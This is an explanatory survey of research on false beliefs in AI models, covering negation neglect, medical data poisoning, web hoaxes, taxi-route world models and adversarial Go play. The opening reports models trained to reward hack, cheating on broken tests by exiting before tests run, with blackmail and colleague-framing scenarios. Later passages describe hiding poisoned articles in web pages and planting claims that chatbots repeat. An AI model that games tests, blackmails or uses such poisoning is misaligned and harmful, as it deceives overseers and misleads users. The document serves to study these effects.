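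The researchers wrote about 56,000 documents, totalling some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. After fine-tuning on these, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile instructions and in debate. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so it had to cheat to pass. It could do this, for example, by ending the program before any test ran.

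Jose and Stastny scored the resulting models for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combined ratings of simulated conversations with results from two scenarios, one where the model could blackmail somebody and one where it could frame a colleague. Five models that learned to cheat without reading the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Four that read the documents before learning to cheat scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so the planted belief seems to have increased misconduct. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a difference this large. A prompt that called the cheating acceptable did keep misconduct low in models that had not read the documents.

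In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model didn't have. After this model learned to cheat, it justified ethical choices by their consequences far more often, as intended. They conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model picks up in pretraining.

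This fits the results for gravity, where the model also kept the old law underneath the new one. The comparison isn't exact, because "reward hacking is acceptable" is partly a value judgement, while the cake claim is purely factual. The documents also increased misconduct in the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning, so they may have strengthened the association they were meant to break. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one set of programming problems, and their 200 million tokens are far fewer than the trillions that may be used in pretraining.

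## Training documents that warn a claim is false

In most of these experiments, the documents presented their claims as true, though Slocum and colleagues also tried adding a notice that a document was false. In May 2026, Harry Mayne, Lev McKinney and four colleagues reported experiments with much stronger warnings. In one test, they fine-tuned language models on documents that described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics but also warned at length that the story was fabricated. The models then answered questions as if he had won. Mayne and colleagues call this negation neglect.

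A lot of text on the web pairs a false claim with some sign that the claim is false, such as fact-checks, retracted papers and novels. To keep a model's beliefs accurate, a developer can label this text, rewrite it or leave it out of the training data. Labelling keeps all the text, but it helps only if the label changes what the model learns.

### Six invented claims

Mayne and colleagues made up six claims. One was that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. A language model wrote a varied set of documents for each claim that treated it as true, much as in Slocum and colleagues' method. The researchers then made two altered sets. In the first, several sentences before and after each document warned that its content was false and that nobody should believe it. The second set also had a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

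The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion weights, for each claim. To measure belief, they asked 50 questions about each claim. Some were open questions, some had a blank to fill in, and some challenged the claim to test whether the model had only learned to repeat it. The belief rate is the share of answers that treated the claim as true.

The average belief rate was 2.5 per cent before fine-tuning. It rose to 92.4 per cent after training on the documents without warnings, and to 88.6 per cent after training on the documents with warnings. The warnings therefore reduced the increase by about 4 percentage points. Adding reminders around every sentence made little difference. Kimi K2.5, GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model with 35 billion weights also showed the effect, so it isn't limited to one developer's models.

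### Where the denial appears

The warnings failed when they were in separate sentences from the claim. Mayne and colleagues also generated documents that described a claim as a myth, with the denial in the same sentence as the claim, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold". Belief in the two claims they tested this way was 0 per cent and 7 per cent.

The 7 per cent came from a claim that Brennan Holloway works as a dentist. Holloway is an invented character, so the model had no earlier beliefs about him. After training, it denied the claim when asked open questions but still sometimes filled in a blank in a sentence with "dentist". Training on many denials had apparently linked his name to dentistry. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict the words about dentistry, belief fell to 1.6 per cent.

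Corrections worked better than bare warnings but worse than denials inside the sentence. With corrections added, such as that Noah Lyles was the real winner of the 100 metres, belief in the false claims was still 39.9 per cent. It was highest for the more plausible claims.

The researchers then tried four other kinds of label on the smaller Qwen model, including one that described the claim as fictional and one that gave it a 3 per cent chance of being true. With every label, average belief rose from 12 per cent to above 97 per cent after training, whether the label appeared only at the start and end of the document or around every relevant sentence.

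Warnings about conduct can fail in the same way. Mayne and colleagues wrote conversations in which an AI assistant behaves badly, and put a notice before each one that the model should not produce responses like these. After training on them, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters behaved badly about as often as one trained on the same conversations without the notice. This didn't happen in every model they tried, but a developer who writes about misconduct to warn future models can't assume they will learn the warning.

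### Reading a warning and training on it

Models mostly understood the same warnings when they read them in context. When Mayne and colleagues put the documents with warnings into the prompt without any fine-tuning, the belief rate was 15.3 per cent. So the models could work out from the documents that Sheeran didn't win, but training on them didn't store that conclusion in the weights.

Language models also make mistakes with negation in context. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37 to 71 per cent of cases, the models gave the same answer as they did without the "not", which here is Madrid. According to the paper, a person uses the original answer to work out what to exclude, whereas the models only suppress it, and they still give it when the suppression is too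 weak. This task differs from judging a document because the model has to find another answer as well as reject one. But the result suggests that the gap between how models handle negation in context and in training depends on the type of negation, and that a model may miss a single "not" even if it can handle a document with many warnings.

### Why the warnings might fail

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the words in a document. A document with a warning still contains the sentence saying that Sheeran won, so training makes that sentence more probable. But the model could learn to predict the sentence without believing it, by learning that Sheeran lost and that documents with a certain kind of warning describe him winning.

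Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict documents containing a false claim without coming to believe the claim. They fine-tuned the 35-billion-weight Qwen model on documents about an invented eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015, with warnings throughout that the claim was false. They mixed in 150 questions whose answers denied the eruption or didn't mention it. When questioned, the model kept its true belief that the eruption hadn't happened. Its prediction error on new documents of the same kind fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same final error as without the 150 questions. When the researchers then removed the questions and continued training on the documents, the model's belief in the eruption quickly rose.

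The equal errors show that a model that rejects the claim can predict the documents just as well as one that believes it, so learning to predict them doesn't require belief. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to learn one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well, and that this bias favors representing claims as true. They say this explanation is partial because they don't know where the bias comes from.

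In a short experiment that they left out of the paper, they put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message before each document, and trained the model to predict the document but not the paragraph. The model did not come to believe the claim. One possible reason is that the model could get the claim from the message, so predicting the document depended less on storing the claim in the weights. Sutradhar and Roger used a similar arrangement for their tags.

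Readers who discussed the results online with the researchers proposed other explanations. One was that the models are behaving rationally, because a specific denial can be evidence that somebody had grounds for the accusation. If a newspaper furiously denied that the prime minister had met a particular man in a furniture shop last Tuesday, readers would be more suspicious than if they had seen nothing. However, if this explanation were right, "the following is false: Sheeran won" and "Sheeran did not win" should be equally suspicious, but the models learned opposite things from them.

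People are also more likely to believe a statement they have encountered before, even if it is false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. But the researchers replied that, as far as they know, warnings like theirs cancel the effect in people, though they were unsure whether this holds in the long term.

The effect could also come from the fine-tuning method. Mayne and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Perhaps this changes a model's outputs without properly updating its stored knowledge. Their results were stable across different numbers of added weights, up to the maximum their training service allowed, but they haven't tested the effect when training adjusts all the weights.

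The researchers think the unfamiliar format is a plausible explanation. Few documents on the web tell a full story and interrupt it every other sentence to call it a lie, so models may never have learned from pretraining what such interruptions mean. An informal experiment tested a version of this idea with several framings of one false claim. The notice "The document below is false" had little effect, but attributing the story to a known fiction author significantly reduced belief, as did a denial of similar length from a credible expert.

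Another reader pointed out that with a single claim, the model might have learned to disbelieve that claim without using the label. The experimenter agreed that this and differences in phrasing largely explained the result, which had seemed to show that models respond to kinds of labels they have seen before. Mentioning athletics or medals in the label seemed to make a significant difference. If that holds up, a label may work better when it names what is false, which would fit the partial success of the corrections that named Noah Lyles.

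### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Models don't believe that Harry Potter is real after pretraining, and several readers took this as evidence that negation neglect is confined to fine-tuning. The comparison has a weakness, since many web documents simply describe him as a character in books and films. Those documents resemble training documents that deny a claim in the same sentence that states it, which models learn from correctly.

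Pretraining data is also more varied than the data in these experiments. The model is fine-tuned on thousands of documents about Sheeran's victory and few or none about the real race. In pretraining, a false story is mixed with true accounts of the same event, and a model that predicted the false story everywhere would predict the true accounts badly. To predict both, it has to learn when each applies. In support of this, the researchers recalled that when half of the documents presented a claim as true and the other half denied it within the sentence, belief in the more egregious claims ended up near zero.

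A model can also treat a planted story as fiction when it already knows similar fiction. One of the researchers fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 on documents about an earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023. When asked about major events in the city that year, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its chain of thought, then dismissed it as coming from a film such as *San Andreas* (2015). Adding warnings to the documents didn't make the model dismiss the earthquake as fiction much more often. The researcher suspects the training was too gentle to give the belief a fair chance to form.

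Retracted scientific papers would be a natural test, because publishers usually leave the text unchanged and add a notice. In rough early trials, Mayne and colleagues found cases where a model gave a retracted paper's conclusion when asked about the subject, but identified the paper as retracted when asked about the paper itself. This resembles negation neglect, but the training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, which had no notice.

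A better test would be to pretrain a model on warnings about many different claims, along with documents that consistently treat those claims as false. The model might then learn a general rule about what the warnings mean. The researchers tried a small version of this, with mixed to negative results. Sutradhar and Roger had more success teaching a general rule, but they used 10,000 claims, and their rule was to believe whatever the tag contained. They included true claims because the model might otherwise have learned to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood, but they didn't test whether such a sign would work as a warning.

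On this evidence, negation neglect probably has less effect in pretraining than the 88.6 per cent figure suggests, at least for famous subjects with many accurate documents. An obscure claim that appears only in a few labelled documents is closer to what the experiments tested, so the label is much less likely to keep a model from believing it.

### Removing or rewriting false text

Anyone who can reliably label a false document can also delete it. Deletion keeps the model from learning the claim from that document, but leaves it with no information on the subject. Slocum and colleagues found that an unmodified model readily accepted a false search result. Rewriting the text so that the sentence itself denies the claim also gives the model the truth, but takes more work.

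Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, used a real rumour to compare the effects of training on false, corrected and neutral text. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text in the same positions. The 100 passages made up less than 2 per cent of the training text. The researchers repeated each training run three times and asked each model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

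The models trained on the false posts claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests. Those trained on the corrected posts did so in 3 of 36, and those trained on the neutral text in 1 of 36. The neutral text is roughly what a perfect filter would leave, so removing the false posts and rewriting them both prevented most of the false claims. The difference of two answers is too small to show which method is better. The three models trained on the false posts also varied a lot, making the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 answers each.

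A correction has to address the claim about arrests, which is the main falsehood, as well as the number. Some of the models that asserted arson arrests no longer gave the figure of 183. In a further experiment, Tian and Rizoiu combined the misleading wording about arrests with the accurate count of 24, and the models still asserted arrests.

Correcting the model afterwards is harder. To study this, Tian and Rizoiu used a game in which a fixed program must find a country's capital among eight cards, using only a language model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Each question asks whether the capital is among a particular four of the cards. The correct answers for any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer never changes the result. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and compared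 them with models trained on true statements.

In direct comparisons of the two capitals' probabilities, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. But with these models, the program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the models trained on true statements. It also made more mistakes of other kinds, because a mixture of true and false answers can point to a third city. With Gemma-2-9B, it found the right capital in 61.7 per cent of games, down from 88.1 per cent.

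Later training on true statements restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions in the game. A developer who tested the models only by asking for the capital of France would have thought they were fully corrected. This is a reason to deal with false text before training, if developers can find it.

### Planted medical falsehoods

People who plant false text will try to hide it. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. An account of the study from NYU Langone, the hospital system where one of the researchers works, describes how an attacker could hide a fake article in the invisible code of a web page. Human visitors wouldn't see the article, but programs that gather training text would collect it. One of the team's fabricated examples was a study on the safety of opening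 a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The team used AI to generate misinformation on medical topics and put it into the training data. Corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data, or one part in 100,000, significantly increased the risk of medical harm from the resulting model. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, that would be 10 million tokens, about half of what Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single claim. The physician Babatunde Carew, who appraised the study for other doctors, considers the team's use of only one collection of training text a significant limitation.

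The standard tests of medical language models did not detect the corrupted models. One likely reason is that these tests cover a broad field, while the planted text concerns a few topics, so a model can give dangerous advice on those topics and lose hardly any marks. Tian and Rizoiu found much the same with a model trained on false capitals. On 14,042 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, it scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than a model trained on true capitals, so nearly all of the decline came from the extra training, whether or not the statements were true.

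Alber and colleagues' remedy is to check the model's answers, without changing its training data or weights. Software compares the relationships in an answer with those in a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. It flags the ones that don't match. In a simulation, this caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from corrupted models. The method works with any model and runs in nearly real time on ordinary computers.

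A check on answers can protect patients even if nobody finds the planted text. But it misses about 8 per cent of harmful content, and the 91.9 per cent figure doesn't measure how often the software flags sound advice. The graph also has to be accurate and up to date, since a correct answer about a new treatment may not match an outdated graph. The false belief remains in the model's weights and can affect any output the software doesn't check.

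### An invented eye disease

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that haven't been through peer review) online about bixonimania, a condition they had invented. It supposedly gives people sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after too much blue light from screens.

The papers were deliberately easy to recognize as a hoax. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explained that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that he worked at a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. The papers included thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and listed the Sideshow Bob Foundation as a funder. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I.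 Knew It Was Fake*, at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up".

Chatbots soon presented the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. Chatbots also brought up the disease in response to some questions that mentioned only symptoms. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis or allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out. A peer-reviewed article also cited one of the papers, and the journal later retracted the article.

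Osmanovic Thunström attributes these answers mainly to training data, in particular to Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use. But a chatbot with web search can also find a false claim when a user asks a question, so the claim can be in its context without being in its weights. The dates suggest that Copilot did this. To Vima's *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) dates Copilot's answer to 13 April 2024, four weeks after the first blog post. The first paper came out on 26 April, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, so Copilot can't have relied on it. The blog post is unlikely to have reached the weights in time either, because developers normally take months to collect text, train a model and release it.

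Copilot's answer could also have been a guess. A model whose training data never included the word "bixonimania" may still produce a vague sentence about a rare condition, just as DeepSeek-V3 guessed birthdays. Gemini's answer is harder to explain as a guess, because nothing in the name suggests blue light.

Later answers could have come from the model's weights or from web search results in its context. ChatGPT might still suggest the disease in 2025, and by then developers had had time to train models on text from the spring of 2024. Asking again with web search turned off can help identify the source. If the model still links bixonimania to blue light and eyelids, the claim is in its weights. A model with a knowledge cutoff before March 2024 can only have got the claim from its context.

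Warnings in the papers, such as "This entire paper is made up", are the kind of separate warning that failed in Mayne and colleagues' training experiments. A model that received the whole paper in context would probably have noticed the joke, but a search tool may pass on only an extract, and the blog posts may not have contained the same clues.

A 2026 case involves search much more clearly. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a made-up contest in South Dakota. He recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the ranking within 24 hours. That is far too soon for retraining. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anybody had searched for the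 topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate.

A reporter at Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself in first place, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain. He guesses this was mainly because he had written about his hoax for the BBC, a much more prominent website, which repeated the claim even though his article made clear that it was untrue. If he is right, debunking the claim helped to spread it.

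The two routes also need different fixes. If a chatbot finds a false page by searching, deleting the page should stop it from repeating the claim once the search index is updated. The preprint server has taken down both papers on bixonimania, but that doesn't remove them from copies of the web that developers collected earlier, or from the weights of any model already trained on them.

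## A model that predicts taxi routes from a wrong map

The false claims about Ed Sheeran's gold medal and bixonimania each concern a single fact. An AI system can also be wrong about the structure of a whole domain, such as which streets in a city meet and where each one leads. A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings are arranged and how they change.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi directions through Manhattan. The models almost always gave legal turns, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from one model's routes contained roads that couldn't exist. They concluded that the model was very far from learning the real map. A later study of the same model found an accurate map inside it and traced many of the errors to the model losing track of where the taxi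 was.

### Learning Manhattan from directions

The city's taxi records give the start and end of each ride but not the route, so Vafa and colleagues generated routes on a digital map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move, such as north or north-east, but not the intersections along the way. A model would therefore have to infer the layout of the city from the directions.

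The researchers trained separate models on three sets of routes. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes, and the second had 31 million routes that were shortest after the length of each street was randomly changed to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks through the city. Each model's top choice for the next move in a partial route was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. When the model trained on shortest routes planned new trips, 97 per cent of its routes were the shortest possible.

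### Two tests on four junctions

A model can give legal moves without having any map. Suppose a town has four junctions at the corners of a square, joined by two-way streets. A driver can get from the north-west corner to the south-east corner by going east and then south, or south and then east. A model with the right map should allow the same continuations after both routes, because they lead to the same place. Vafa and colleagues check for this with a test called sequence compression. Their other test, sequence distinction, checks whether a model treats routes to different places differently.

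A model that always reverses the last move goes west after a move east and north after a move south. On two-way streets this is always legal, so its next-move accuracy is 100 per cent, but it fails both tests. The routes "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to D, yet the model allows only north after the first and only west after the second. It also allows the same continuations after "east", which leads to B, as after "south, east", which leads to D, although a driver can go south from B but not from D.

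For the taxi models, the researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. In the compression test, they generated 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed if it didn't allow all of them after the other. The distinction test has two scores, recall and precision. Recall is the percentage of continuations that really separate two places that the model also treats as separating them. Precision is the percentage of continuations the model treats as separating the places that really do separate them.

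The researchers also forced detours. At each step, with some fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

| Measure | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top next move is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction, precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
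| Distinction, recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of detour | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of detour | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of detour | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The model that planned shortest routes well could hardly recover from a wrong turn. The random-walk model did much better, but it gave valid routes only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers forced it to make its least likely legal move at three-quarters of the steps. Its compression score fell from 100 per cent with single-move continuations to 50 per cent with full-length ones.

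Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A model trained on championship games scored 0 per cent on compression. When they replaced a tenth of its moves with other legal ones, it completed a legal game only about 5 per cent of the time. A model trained on synthetic games scored 98 per cent, and the replacements barely affected it. Championship games, like the shortest taxi routes, cover only a small part of what the rules allow.

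### An accurate map and a lost taxi

The researchers had the random-walk model generate routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections, then used software to reconstruct its map from them. The software used real streets wherever it could and invented one only when a route required it. The resulting map included streets labelled north-west that headed east from an intersection, and streets that would have to pass over others. As a check, the researchers corrupted correct routes at random, at the same rate as the model's errors. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors didn't look like occasional slips by a system with the right map.

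Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same model's activations in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They averaged the activations at each intersection, then located the taxi on new rides by finding the average most similar to the current activations. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, this gave the right location at least 90 per cent of the time. The activations also contained information about the streets. Probes correctly predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89 per cent of cases, even at intersections left out of the probes' training.

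The model also used this information. When Beckmann and colleagues edited its activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection beside its destination, the model chose the right move from the new location in 93 per cent of 200 trials. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that move in 8 per cent. Herrmann and Levinstein require this kind of intervention before calling an internal state a belief.

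The errors arise because the model's representations of different intersections overlap. There are more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation between their representations fits into 244 dimensions. Usually the signal for the taxi's true location is the strongest. When it weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model outputs a move that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The overlap is partly helpful, since intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar representations, and if the model confuses two of those, its next move can still be legal.

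The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in ordinary rides are like this. In rides like those behind the strange map, they made up 5.4 per cent of positions but accounted for 57 per cent of the failures. The model's errors were not spread at random along its rides, which also helps to explain why the check with corrupted routes was misleading.

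The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the model correctly located the taxi at the end of both routes. In the failures, it lost its place later, during the continuation. When the routes stayed the same and only the destination was moved farther away, the score fell from 98 to 17 per cent. With the most distant destinations, a typical continuation had 85 moves, so 30 continuations gave the model about 2,550 chances to fail.

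On this evidence, the random-walk model had a largely correct map of Manhattan but a false belief about the taxi's location. That false belief doesn't explain every failure, though. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the correct location after each move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, but compression rose only from 52 to 69 per cent, and success with forced detours only from 63 to 72 per cent.

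The two models trained on shortest routes are better examples of a missing map. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13 per cent of intersections in one and 17 per cent in the other. Vafa and colleagues had trained a probe that identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time in both models, so whether a model appears to have a map depends partly on how researchers read its activations. But both models did badly on the behavioural tests, which fits the lower figures.

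Varied training data therefore did the most to make the map accurate. The quantity of data alone probably does not explain the result, because the model trained on 31 million routes with traffic did no better than the one trained on 2.9 million shortest routes. Changing the training method may also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes models that also learn to predict their own next internal state, and reports a compression score of 71 per cent on the random-walk data. Beckmann and colleagues measured 56 per cent for a model of this kind, compared with 52 per cent for an ordinary model of the same size.

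### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits decades before Isaac Newton explained those orbits with a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were nearly perfect, even for systems it had never seen.

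They then fine-tuned the model to output the strength of the force on a planet. In Newton's law this is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. A model that already represented the masses and distances should need only a few examples. To see what it had learned, the researchers used software that searches for a formula matching a set of predictions. On five different samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't mention distance at all. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the software recovered the correct law every time.

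That comparison is a little unfair, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the model couldn't have learned the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force readings from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal the masses, and still got a nonsensical formula.

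Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. Before training, the model had no information about which bins were close together, and even after training its representation of space was rough. A circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points, which would make it hard to compute a distance, let alone a force.

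Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise added during training to make the models robust to their own errors. When a model could see the last 100 positions, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it could see only the last two, the force became almost perfectly readable, and the ellipse less so. There is a simple reason to expect the second result. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

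$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t(\Delta t)^2,$$

where $\mathbf a_t$ is its acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model with only two positions to go on can hardly predict the next one without computing something like $\mathbf a_t$.

The models that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, so training for accurate prediction doesn't favor Newton's account. An ellipse is a true description of an orbit, but it helps little with other questions about forces. Liu and colleagues used a simpler simulation in which every sun had the same mass, so their results don't show that a model would learn how force depends on mass.

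Large language models, by contrast, have read plenty of physics. Vafa and colleagues gave three of them, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of those moments, without saying that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and three models from 2025, but it suggests that a model may know a law without recognising when to use it.

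### When competence requires an accurate model

Other researchers have proved that sufficiently competent agents must have accurate world models. Their results use regret, the difference between how well an agent does and how well the best possible agent would do. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an agent whose environment may change, such as when somebody fixes the value of one variable. If the agent's regret stays below some limit across a large set of such changes, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The reconstruction is exact if the agent has no regret. For example, two hypotheses about sleep and mood can fit every record equally well, but an agent that chooses well both before and after somebody hands out sleeping pills must be acting on the right one.

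In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that the next state depends only on the current one and on what the agent does. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent will push a stiff door ten times, and must first choose whether to aim for the door opening more than $k$ times or at most $k$ times. If the agent chooses "more than $k$" up to $k=6$ and "at most $k$" from $k=7$, it is acting as if each push has about a 70 per cent chance of working. More pushes allow a finer estimate, while frequent bad choices make it less accurate. The accuracy of the reconstructed model therefore depends on the agent's regret and on how demanding its goals are.

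These proofs derive the model from the agent's choices, so they don't show that a probe could read it from the activations. They also don't cover the taxi models. Training rewarded those models only for predicting the next move, and Richens and colleagues show that an agent whose goal depends only on the immediate next step can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world. The taxi models also couldn't observe their location directly and had to infer it from the moves so far. Most importantly, the proofs apply only to agents that do well across a wide range of goals or changes, while the models trained on shortest routes did well only on familiar kinds of route and failed after a few detours.

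The same condition limits how useful the proofs are as a safeguard. Nobody can test an agent on every goal or change, and good results on a narrow set of tasks guarantee little about its performance on others. Testing with detours is a practical substitute because it at least shows whether the agent still performs well after a change.

### What consistency can catch

The compression test checks consistency by comparing a model's answers after two routes that should be equivalent. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so a failed check can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. Passing proves much less, because a map of Manhattan with east and west swapped throughout would be consistent but would send every eastbound driver west.

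Language models often fail such checks on tasks they seem to have mastered. Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when the researchers described the same partial information in two different ways, GPT-4 treated the descriptions as equivalent only 21 per cent of the time. In the other cases, it accepted some further statement after one description and rejected the same statement after the other.

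*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies the idea to predictions about the future, where the answers aren't yet available. Suppose a model gives event $P$ a probability of 50 per cent, event $Q$ a probability of 50 per cent if $P$ happens, and both together a probability of 40 per cent. The laws of probability require

$$\Pr(P\text{ and }Q)=\Pr(P)\times\Pr(Q\mid P),$$

which is 25 per cent here. Someone who could bet against the model at these odds would make a certain profit. They could sell it a ticket for 40 cents that pays a dollar if both events happen, and reproduce the same payout with bets on $P$ and on $Q$ given $P$ for 25 cents. That leaves 15 cents whatever happens.

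The paper measures inconsistency by how much such a bettor is guaranteed to gain under a scoring rule. Its formulas also give consistent replacements for the three forecasts, here about 55, 59 and 32 per cent. Under the logarithmic score, the replacements do better than the originals by a total of 0.026, whichever events occur. This improvement is small. If $P$ doesn't happen, the replacements reduce the total penalty from 1.204 to 1.178, while a forecaster who knew the outcome would have no penalty. In that case, the forecast for $P$ has also moved in the wrong direction.

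Researchers can train for consistency as well as check for it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method called internal coherence maximization, which uses no human labels. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels the examples, and software removes contradictions between the labels. The software then divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the other groups, uses that copy to relabel the group, and removes contradictions again. Repeating this favours labels that the model can predict from one another.

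*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and others like it have matched fine-tuning on correct labels. Consistency alone doesn't seem enough to explain this. If every question has two answers and exactly one is right, labelling every answer incorrectly is as consistent as labelling every answer correctly. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained model, having learned from an enormous amount of text, assigns much higher probability to some consistent sets of answers than to others, and the more probable sets are often the true ones.

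The method therefore depends on the model being mostly right about the subject after pretraining. It would probably not remove a falsehood that had been thoroughly trained into a model, such as the false baking temperature in Slocum and colleagues' work. The model's false answers about baking would help predict one another, so relabelling would tend to preserve them.

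## A Go program that misjudges one kind of position

The taxi models learned from routes that researchers had prepared, whereas KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, produces its own training data by playing against itself. It learns from the result of each game, which the rules of Go determine, so no forged document or mistaken rater can mislead it. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found positions where KataGo estimates that it is almost certain to win even though its opponent is about to capture a large part of its stones.

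### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

In the positions that KataGo misjudges, its stones form a ring around a few enemy stones, and more enemy stones surround the ring. KataGo can usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. If it doesn't, the opponent fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which normally decides the game.

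KataGo uses a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning from any position. Before each move, it also examines positions that could follow. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

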